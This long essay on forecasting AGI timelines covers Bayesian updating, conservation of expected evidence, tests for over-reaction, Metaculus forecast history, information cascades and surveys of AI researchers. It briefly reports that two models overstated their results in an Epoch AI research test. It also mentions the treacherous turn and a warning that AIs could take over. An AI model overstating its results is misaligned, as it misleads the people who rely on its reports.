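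In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of automated AI research seriously. But if they are right about the chasm, a forecaster can't assume that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis will soon be good at everything else.

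There is some evidence of a gap within mathematics itself, where AI has become extremely good at answering mathematicians' questions but has not yet shown that it can ask important ones. In late 2023 Yang-Hui He and other researchers proposed the Birch Test, named after the British mathematician Bryan Birch. To pass it, an AI must come up with a conjecture without human guidance, and the conjecture must be clear enough to state precisely and hard enough to keep mathematicians busy. As of September 2026, Yang-Hui He knew of no major conjecture that had passed. A DeepMind discovery about knots failed because the researchers could prove it themselves. A discovery about patterns in elliptic curves is still keeping number theorists busy, but it failed because he and his colleagues had steered the search.

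For timelines, the most important open-ended task is AI research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method and still fell short of a full solution.

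This test doesn't fit neatly into either category, work that can be checked or work that can't. Epoch AI could measure how well each new training method worked, so the task was checkable in principle. But it may differ from mathematics because each check requires an expensive experiment, while Lean can check a step of a proof at almost no cost. If so, AI research will be harder to automate than mathematics but easier than work whose quality nobody can measure. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

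A forecaster can weigh the Riemann proof against Epoch AI's test by comparing three hypotheses. Suppose they start with 60% on slow progress everywhere, 25% on fast progress only where answers are easy to check, and 15% on fast progress everywhere. They think that under these hypotheses, in that order, the proof had a 2%, 20% and 30% chance of appearing by now, and the models had a 95%, 90% and 50% chance of failing the test.

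| Hypothesis | At the start | After the Riemann proof | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow everywhere | 60% | 11% | 14% |
| Fast only where checking is cheap | 25% | 47% | 57% |
| Fast across the board | 15% | 42% | 29% |

The proof nearly rules out the hypothesis of slow progress everywhere, but it does little to separate the other two hypotheses, because both made it fairly likely. Epoch AI's test brings the probability of fast progress across the board back down to 29%, still almost twice its starting value. These numbers are only illustrative, and someone who thinks the proof needed a kind of creativity that would help in any field should give the broad hypothesis a higher likelihood. The models that failed the test were older than the unreleased one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so their failure is somewhat weaker evidence about AI in November.

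### A disappointing surprise

A surprise can also be a reason to lengthen a timeline. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. To them, GPT-5 felt like a modest improvement on models they already had. The launch presentation included charts with obvious errors, and on the first day a fault in the system that chose which model would answer made GPT-5 seem worse than it was. Many users also wanted an older model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

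On the betting site Polymarket, the chance that OpenAI would have the top-ranked model at the end of that month fell within hours from about 75% to under 20%. That market depended on one public ranking of chatbots, not on when AGI would arrive. But critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the release as evidence that making models larger had stopped working, and some newspapers asked whether the AI boom was over.

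METR's measurement of GPT-5, however, was roughly in line with its existing trend. METR put the model's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April. GPT-5 seemed disappointing partly because OpenAI had already released several improved models since GPT-4, so people had seen most of the gain before GPT-5 came out.

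A weak model may mean that progress is slowing, or that the company put fewer resources into it than people assumed, so it helps to check how the model was made here too. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, because it had shifted its effort to cheaper improvements made after the main training run. If so, GPT-5 was a poor test of whether larger training runs still improved models, just as Deep Blue was a poor test of general intelligence.

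Forecasters who had thought a sudden leap possible did have a reason to update. In the worked example, if the AI had failed at the task, the probability of fast progress would have fallen from 30% to 19%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, and after GPT-5 he lowered his probability of AI fully automating AI research within the next few years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI also moved later between April 2025 and January 2026, though GPT-5 was only one of several things he learned about in that time.

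An on-trend result was evidence against both a sudden leap and a plateau, so it should have narrowed forecasts from both ends. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that many of his own forecasts fell between the faster trend and the slower one before it. The faster trend continued, and less than a year after GPT-5 came out, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture.

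## Repeated surprises and updates that could have been predicted

AI progress has surprised many forecasters several times since 2020, usually by being faster than they expected. They may ask whether they could have predicted some of these surprises, and whether they should adjust their forecasts now to allow for the next one. Probability theory gives part of the answer, because it limits how a consistent forecaster's beliefs can change over time.

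### Conservation of expected evidence

Your probability today must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, each weighted by how likely you are to end up holding it. Yudkowsky named this rule conservation of expected evidence. If H is a hypothesis and E is some evidence you are about to look for, it takes two lines to derive:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

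The first line divides the cases where H is true into those where the evidence appears and those where it doesn't. The second line rewrites each part using the definition of conditional probability. P(H given E) is the probability you should hold after seeing the evidence, so the second line is an average of your two possible later probabilities.

Suppose you give a 20% chance that AI will replace human researchers in 2027. You also think there is an 80% chance that an outside report will confirm that AI is speeding up research, and you know you will move to 50% if it does. That case alone contributes 0.8 × 50%, or 40 points, to the average of your possible forecasts after the report. So you should already be at 40% or more, unless moving to 50% would be an overreaction.

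Zvi made a similar complaint in November 2026 about people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. He asked what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace. He thought many of them were making updates they should have made months earlier. His complaint doesn't apply to people who had good reasons to think such a large speed-up unlikely.

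Under this rule, you can't expect to be more worried next year, on average, without being more worried now. You also can't treat opposite results as evidence for the same conclusion. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee described witch trials that took both a woman's fear and her calm as proof of guilt. Someone who believes in Bostrom's treacherous turn can say that good behaviour by AI systems is almost no evidence either way. But if they say that good behaviour makes a hidden plot more likely, they must also accept that bad behaviour makes one less likely.

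You can predict the direction of an update without breaking the rule, though people often think otherwise. If you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you will almost certainly become more confident. Your expected change is still zero, because the 99% chance of gaining one percentage point balances the 1% chance of losing 99.

### Carlsmith's essay

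The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that each time a better model came out, many people who tried it became much more worried about AI. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but he suspected they would react the same way to the next one, even though they could already predict it would be better.

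Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AGI comes by some date and a 20% chance of disaster if it does. Their probability of disaster is 0.5 × 20%, or 10%. As the date approaches, they will probably learn whether AGI is coming, and their probability will either rise to 20% or fall to zero. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 10%. If it rises to 20%, it will most likely fall to zero later, when AGI arrives and the disaster doesn't happen.

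Carlsmith takes a similar case from Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. After a mile you will probably see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. You can be 80% sure of this increase only because it is small compared with the fall to 0% if you do see the sign.

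More generally, the chance that your probability will ever grow by a factor of x is at most 1 in x. If you were at 10% and had more than a 50% chance of reaching 20%, those cases alone would bring your average future probability above 10%. The person in the AGI example has exactly a 50% chance of their probability doubling, which is the maximum.

This matters most for people who give very low probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad once suggested a probability of about one in five million for an AI catastrophe, though he doubts that such estimates make much sense. Someone who really held that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that they will ever raise it to 1%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

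The limit also applies to people who are waiting for a particular sign. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts AI risk below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper within a few years, and would then move to more than 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. Similarly, if people waiting for a fire alarm think one might well ring, their forecast should already reflect some of the worry it would cause.

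### When gut reactions lag behind

Carlsmith thinks people break the rule largely because their gut reactions lag behind their stated beliefs. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used the models of early 2023. That April, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt himself taking more seriously the idea that we live in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months before that such characters were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

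He compares this to young men going to war. If you had asked them beforehand, they might have said the trenches would be horrible and some of their friends would die. They believed this but didn't feel it until they got there.

In one of his examples, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. Before the model exists, they put the chance of disaster at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. When the model arrives and is frighteningly capable, they raise their estimate to 50%. If that reaction is right, their estimate should have been 42% from the start (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%).

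The inconsistency could cost them money. Before the release, they would agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a disaster for $30 if the model turned out to be frightening, because they expect the ticket to be worth only $20 to them in that case. If the model does turn out to be frightening, they think the ticket is worth $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith made a similar mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of sufficiently powerful AI by 2070 at 65%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 5%. That implied that if he saw such AI, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding a catastrophe. When he imagined actually facing it, he realised he would be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

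The later reaction might be the mistaken one. People who are afraid of flying think a crash is much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand to match. Carlsmith agrees that this is a judgement call. He trusts his future self more because he will have seen more evidence by then, and he would also defer to a future self who was less afraid. Conservation of expected evidence shows that 18% now and 50% later are inconsistent, but it can't settle which number is wrong. The forecaster could fix the inconsistency by raising the first number or by deciding not to panic later.

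People's earlier numbers may also not have meant much. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. They have no new evidence that could justify such a jump, but the first number was just a bad guess. He thinks they should admit the mistake and move to the better number rather than protect their record of consistency. So the rule is useful for checking a current forecast, but it's a poor reason to resist revising that forecast later.

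Carlsmith also finds that his own worry varies from day to day. Grace suggests that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and think of different parts on different days. That would explain the swings, but someone whose probabilities are consistent still shouldn't expect many of them. At 20%, such a person has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%. From 30%, the chance of falling back to 20% is at most seven-eighths, because the probability that the event won't happen has to grow from 70% to 80%. The probability of swinging up and back down ten times is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is less than 0.5%.

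### A test for too much movement

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this idea into a general test that requires only the sequence of someone's probabilities. The tester doesn't have to know what the evidence was or how strongly anyone should have reacted to it.

The test compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. If a forecaster is consistent, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because people should change their minds when they learn something, and learning makes them more certain on average.

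This follows from conservation of expected evidence. For one step from p to q, a little algebra gives:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Since the average value of q has to be p, the right side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the probability that both will be heads. The estimate starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, which happens half the time, the estimate falls to zero, and the movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

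Now suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 30%, then 45%, then 60%. The movement is 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.055. Uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24, which counts as a reduction of −0.08. Movement therefore exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.135, when the expected difference is zero. The forecaster has changed their mind a good deal and is less certain than at the start.

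But that proves very little, because a perfectly consistent forecaster could easily have produced the same path. Suppose that at each stage they learn either something encouraging, which raises their forecast to the next number on the path, or something that rules out AGI by 2035, which lowers it to zero. For each forecast to equal the average of the possible next ones, the chances of encouraging news must be two-thirds, two-thirds and three-quarters, which multiply to one-third. So one in three such forecasters would go from 20% to 60% in these steps, and the other two would drop to zero at some stage. On average, both movement and the fall in uncertainty would be 0.08.

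A forecaster who starts at 20% and eventually learns the answer would need a total movement of about 2.2 for the formula in Augenblick and Rabin's paper to reject that single path with 95% confidence. This forecaster has reached 0.055, and going from 60% to the final answer would add at most 0.36. The test works much better on many forecasts of unrelated events. Even then, it mainly detects people who keep drifting back towards 50%, and other tests are better at detecting repeated drift towards one answer.

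Augenblick and Rabin ran their test on more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. Those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting site Betfair moved by close to the right amount, after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

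This suggests that people generally react too much, which is odd if AI forecasters have been reacting too little. But these could both be true. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An AI forecaster could easily do both, by changing a forecast slightly too much after each week's product news and far too little after a result like the Riemann proof.

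### The Metaculus series

Metaculus has the longest public record of a crowd revising its AGI forecasts. The easier of its two main questions, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the harder question requires a single system that can assemble a complicated model car, score at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, pass a programming test, and pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to unmask it.

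| Date | Median, harder question | Median, easier question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Not yet open | 2050 |
| Early 2022 | Mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 2028 |
| Early 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | – |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | – |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2027 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
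| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the medians for early 2020, 2022 and 2023, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives those for October 2022. The later medians come from Metaculus and from copies of its pages.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a dramatic drop in the harder series from a median of 50 years away, but nearly all of the drop in the table happened between early 2022 and early 2023. The median also moved later at least twice. It drifted later throughout 2021, then went from April 2030 to June 2033 between February and October 2025. By mid-2026 it was almost back to where it had been at the start of 2025.

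Changes in wording probably explain little of the drop, because the easier question has different conditions and its median also fell over the same period, by about 17 years. Somebody does seem to have revised the harder question after it opened, since its conditions refer to exam questions that researchers published some weeks later and to a model car from "circa 2021". Metaculus also used to call the question's subject "artificial general intelligence" and now calls it a "general AI system".

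The crowd also changed. In the spring of 2022, the number of people forecasting on one of the questions rose from 284 to 354 in about a month, while its median moved six years earlier. If the newcomers joined because new research papers had excited or alarmed them, the median could have moved a long way without anyone changing their mind.

It is harder to tell under-reaction from a run of related surprises. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI progress is fast. They expect 80% of years to be impressive if it is, and 30% if it isn't. Then three impressive years occur in a row.

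| Year | Chance of an impressive year, as judged beforehand | Probability of fast progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 53% |
| 2 | 57% | 75% |
| 3 | 68% | 89% |

This forecaster updates in the same direction three times without making a mistake. The chance of three such updates was 17% from the start. All three years were surprising because progress was fast and the forecaster didn't know it, but each one surprised them less than the one before. A forecaster who is as surprised by the third impressive year as by the first isn't learning from them.

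Some evidence suggests that the crowd was slow to react in 2021. In the discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), the writer Gwern recalled a year of important research showing that larger models kept getting better. The median forecast nevertheless kept moving later, then reversed without any obvious event to explain it.

The forecasters had some reasons to expect slower progress, though. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people calculated that at this rate a single run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend would have to stop, and AI progress might well stop with it. In fact computing power was growing much more slowly, and models were getting more out of it than people thought. Another commenter under Chris_Leong's post pointed out that before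 the public could use these models, the excitement about them sounded just like the hype around IBM's Watson, which had come to little.

Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) also asked people to predict a future forecast. It opened before the harder question existed, so it was presumably about the easier one. The crowd's median guess was May 2035, and it gave a 25% chance to a date before May 2031. The answer was June 2030. The crowd had underestimated how far opinion would move, but not by enough to call it irrational.

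The movement test can't settle the question, because it applies to probabilities and the series consists of dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that no sequence of expected values can prove a forecaster inconsistent unless you also know how uncertain the forecaster was. Medians are even less informative, because a consistent forecaster can expect their own median to move in a particular direction. Suppose you give a 40% chance to AGI in 2030 and 60% to AGI in 2060, and will learn tomorrow which is right. Your median today is 2060. There is a 40% chance it will move to 2030 tomorrow, so on average you should expect it to move 12 years earlier.

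One way around this is to follow the probability of AGI by a fixed date. Metaculus publishes the dates by which the crowd gives a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI. Drawing a straight line between them puts the probability of AGI by April 2030 at roughly 50% in the February 2025 reading, 38% in August, 33% in October and 44% in mid-2026. The total movement is only about 0.03. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, so the test would need about a hundred unrelated questions with similar movement to be informative.

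The drop in 2022 probably reflected both real surprise and some catching up after 2021. Nobody can say how much each contributed without knowing what the forecasters had expected.

### When to correct in advance

A forecaster who has repeatedly been wrong in the same direction can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely their method is to be biased. Suppose they start with a 30% chance that it is biased, in which case 90% of events happen before their median date, and a 70% chance that it is sound, in which case half do. Four events in a row then come early. If the four are independent, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 ÷ 0.5)⁴, or about 10, and the probability of bias rises to 82%. There is now an 83% chance that the next event will happen before the median date their method gives. The forecaster should therefore give that date a probability of 83% and choose an earlier date as their median.

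If all four events came early because of a single breakthrough, they count as only one surprise. The probability of bias is then 44%, and the chance of arrival by the old median date rises to 67%. For the same reason, the recent record of AI forecasts is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Todd found that almost everyone he checked, himself included, had expected slower progress than occurred, but all of their forecasts covered the same 18 months of unusually fast progress.

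The record over a longer period is also mixed. On Metaculus' early AI questions, forecasters if anything expected slightly more progress than there was. In early 2023, they gave a 50% chance that somebody would announce a weakly general AI by January 2026, and in mid-2026 that question was still open. This may be due more to the question than to AI progress, since one of its conditions is exploring all 24 rooms of an old video game, and a company has little reason to prove that its model can do this. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research, so automatically moving them all towards faster progress would have made them worse.

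Correcting a forecast for past errors makes most sense when the errors come from several separate causes and the forecaster still uses the method that produced them. Finding out what went wrong is even better. If a forecaster was too slow because they ignored how much AI speeds up AI research, they should add that to their model. They shouldn't also move their forecast date earlier because of their bad record, since that would count the same mistake twice.

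People often overcorrect by extrapolating the updates themselves. In March 2023 a commenter under Chris_Leong's post fitted a straight line to the Metaculus medians for AGI's arrival and found that they were moving earlier by 5.5 years every year. If that continued, the median would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the medians since the start of 2022 moved earlier by 16 years per year, which would put AGI's arrival on 31 October 2023.

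If AGI is forecast to be 10 years away and the forecast date moves 16 years earlier each year, that date and the current date meet after 10 ÷ 17 of a year, or about seven months. But the crowd's forecast had moved that far because of what the crowd learned in 2022, and the median already reflected that. To keep moving at the same rate, it would have needed an equally large surprise in the same direction every year. By February 2025 the median was only about a year and a half earlier than in early 2023, and then it started moving later.

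After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). One reason was that he no longer thought AI would probably complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. For that, the length of task would have to double every 96 days, about twice as fast as the long-term trend. Evidence from 2026 then pointed back toward shorter timelines. A forecaster who had decided in early 2025 that their forecasts were always too slow, and moved their dates earlier, would have seemed wrong by October and right a year later.

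## How much other people's forecasts should count

Most people who forecast AI rely heavily on other people's forecasts. By late 2026 they could choose from researchers who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2042, company leaders who expected human-level AI before 2030, and bond prices that were hard to reconcile with either. Averaging these would be a mistake, because some opinions contain much more information than others and many are partly copied from others.

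### When an opinion is evidence

Someone's opinion is evidence about AI only if it depends on the facts about AI. They have to know something you don't, so a person whose only source is a newspaper article you have also read doesn't qualify. They also have to be someone who would have said something else if the facts had been different, which rules out a person who has predicted AGI within five years every year since 1990.

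The likelihood ratio measures how much an opinion should count, as it does for any other evidence. Suppose a founder who is raising money and a professor who dislikes hype each say whether AGI is near or far. The percentages are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Speaker | Chance of saying "near" if it is near | Chance of saying "near" if it is far | Likelihood ratio of "near" | Likelihood ratio of "far" |
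|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 1/6 |
| Professor | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1/1.4 |

If you start with a 20% probability that AGI is near, hearing "near" from the founder should raise it only to 25%, while hearing it from the professor should raise it to 60%. But if the founder says AGI is far away, your probability should drop to 4%. A biased person's opinion can still be very informative when it goes against their bias.

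### Incentives in both directions

Company leaders have an incentive to say that AGI is near because it helps them raise money and hire people. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that leaders at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert on the LEAP panel expected much slower progress.

The sceptic Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down gave the companies free publicity by insisting that AGI was close, and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He may be right about the effect, but a warning is still evidence about timelines if the speaker would have kept quiet had AGI looked far off, no matter who profits from it.

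Academics have incentives too, in their case to predict later dates, because a professor who wrongly predicts AGI in five years will look gullible, but a fifty-year forecast probably can't be checked until the professor has retired. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff may have seen results that academics haven't, which would be a reason to trust them more. But they may also have absorbed their employers' optimism, or taken the job because they already expected explosive growth, neither of which would be.

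The leaders' record depends on how you score it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts three of their predictions for 2025 as misses: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Todd, by contrast, found the leaders only a little too optimistic, and thinks you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

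These verdicts are compatible, because yes-or-no grading marks a prediction that comes true six months late as wrong, just like one that never comes true. The Ledger is also designed to collect the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful. Todd's rule is based on only 18 months of evidence, though, and nobody knows whether it would work for a prediction about 2029.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano warned on a podcast that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon and that AIs could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. Zvi reports that Christiano had first given three days of talks, after METR published its findings on Anthropic. Christiano had taken the side of gradual progress in the Olympiad bet, so his warning should count for more than the same warning from someone who had been giving it for a decade.

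But Christiano was partly reacting to METR's report, and so was the AI Futures Project when it brought its dates forward that month. If you update on the report, then on the AI Futures Project's new forecast and then on Christiano's, you may be counting much of the same evidence three times. Christiano adds his judgement of what the findings mean, along with anything he knows that METR didn't publish. The takeover he warns about requires AI that is both powerful and hostile to human control, so someone who trusts his view of the pace but doubts his view of the danger should accept only part of his warning.

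### Copying and cascades

In 1992 economists showed that copying can leave a large crowd knowing little more than one person. Abhijit Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing between two restaurants. General reputation slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have private tips that B is better. The one person with a tip for A chooses first. The second person sees this, decides the two tips cancel out, and chooses A on reputation. The third person can tell that the second would have chosen A whatever their tip was, so the third is in the same position as the second and also picks A. Everyone after them does the same, so all 100 people eat at A even though 99 had tips for B.

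Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a similar model the same year and called the result an information cascade. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and forecasters announce one after another which they think it is. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and goes by it in a tie. The first forecaster says "near". If the second also says "near", the third's private evidence can't outweigh both forecasts, so the third says "near" regardless, and so does everyone afterwards.

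A cascade starts as soon as one side is two announcements ahead. In each pair of forecasters, there is a 49% chance that both have correct evidence and a 9% chance that both have misleading evidence. Otherwise their announcements cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. So the crowd ends up wrong with probability 9 ÷ (49 + 9), or about 16%, however many people join it. If 101 forecasters each announced only what their own evidence suggested, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

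This happens because people see what others concluded but not why. If forecasters published their probabilities and reasons, later forecasters could work out how much evidence each one had and add it up. A signed statement with a thousand names is a poor way to pool knowledge because it leaves this information out. Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in the restaurant can work out that the crowd's choice rests on one tip, so a single good review of B might be enough to make them all leave.

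### How many opinions are there?

Forecasters who never copy one another can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers and look at the same charts. Suppose that each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of k independent forecasts would have a variance of σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be as good as the n correlated ones:

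effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, 20 forecasters count as 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9, independent forecasters. If the correlation is 0.1, they count as about 6.9. As the number of forecasters grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.5 even a million forecasters count as no more than two independent ones.

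Whether opinions are independent can greatly change an update. Suppose one forecaster's opinion that AGI is near has a likelihood ratio of 2. Twenty independent opinions would have a combined ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million, and would raise a 20% probability to near-certainty. If the 20 opinions count as only 1.9 independent ones, the combined ratio is 2^1.9, or about 3.7, which raises 20% to 48%. Using the effective number as an exponent is a rule of thumb, but 3.7 is much closer to the true ratio than a million.

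Nobody can calculate ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AGI forecasts because AGI hasn't arrived yet. But Todd found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all erred in the same direction on shorter-term questions, which suggests ρ is fairly high. It therefore makes sense to look for people who are likely to be wrong for different reasons. An economist who studies how slowly firms adopt technology may add more than another ten machine-learning researchers.

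### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys have thousands of respondents, so chance in who answered barely affects the results, but mistakes that most researchers share still do. These surveys also show how unsettled individual forecasts are.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Most estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 45 years. A random subset estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 122 years. (Yudkowsky counted from 2017 and quoted the figures as 44 and 121.) An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The occupation date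 should therefore be no later than the task date, but it was 77 years later.

Yudkowsky thought this happens when people have to estimate something they can't and fall back on whatever sounds respectable. Others suspected that the order of the questions was responsible. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had given dates for truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected machines to take over especially late. Someone who had just answered 100 years for one job could hardly answer 45 for all of them, and the median forecasts for AI researchers alone ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied.

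In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues found the gap again in 2023 and say they don't know what causes it. Besides the order of the questions, they mention that only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The word "occupation" may also make people think of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption. Asking some researchers about all occupations without the earlier questions could test the order explanation.

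| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. A change of wording moves the dates by more than half a century, so the dates themselves deserve little trust. The changes since 2022 are more trustworthy because the questions stayed almost the same and the dates for both versions moved earlier in both later rounds.

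Even the task dates combine two quite different sets of answers. Half the respondents gave the probability of reaching the milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which its probability would reach certain levels. The two questions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. Grace and colleagues weight the two equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

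Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey answers. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, took the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is much more confident that summaries should show how far researchers disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He also found that other people had reported the task result (2047) much more often than the occupation result (2116), so most readers have heard only the earlier date.

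Researchers don't seem to know how much they disagree. Only 10% of those asked in 2023 thought their view of the date differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last that machines would take over, perhaps because people see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's.

Critics often worry about who answers these surveys. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace points out that the invitations don't mention risk. She adds that in 2023, researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% to an outcome like human extinction, the same as everyone else. The one clear bias she found in the timelines makes the dates slightly too late, because people who had studied in Asia expected machines to outdo humans earlier but were less likely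 to respond. She still describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

Wording can cause errors in better-resourced surveys too. When the LEAP panel launched in late 2025, its organisers reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that this misdescribed the question, which had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had happened. A panellist could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not say this. The organisers corrected both the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* and the full report. A commenter under titotal's post added that even the survey's "slow progress" scenario assumed more capable AI than many forecasters expected by 2030, which may have pulled the answers towards faster progress.

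### Who has been right so far

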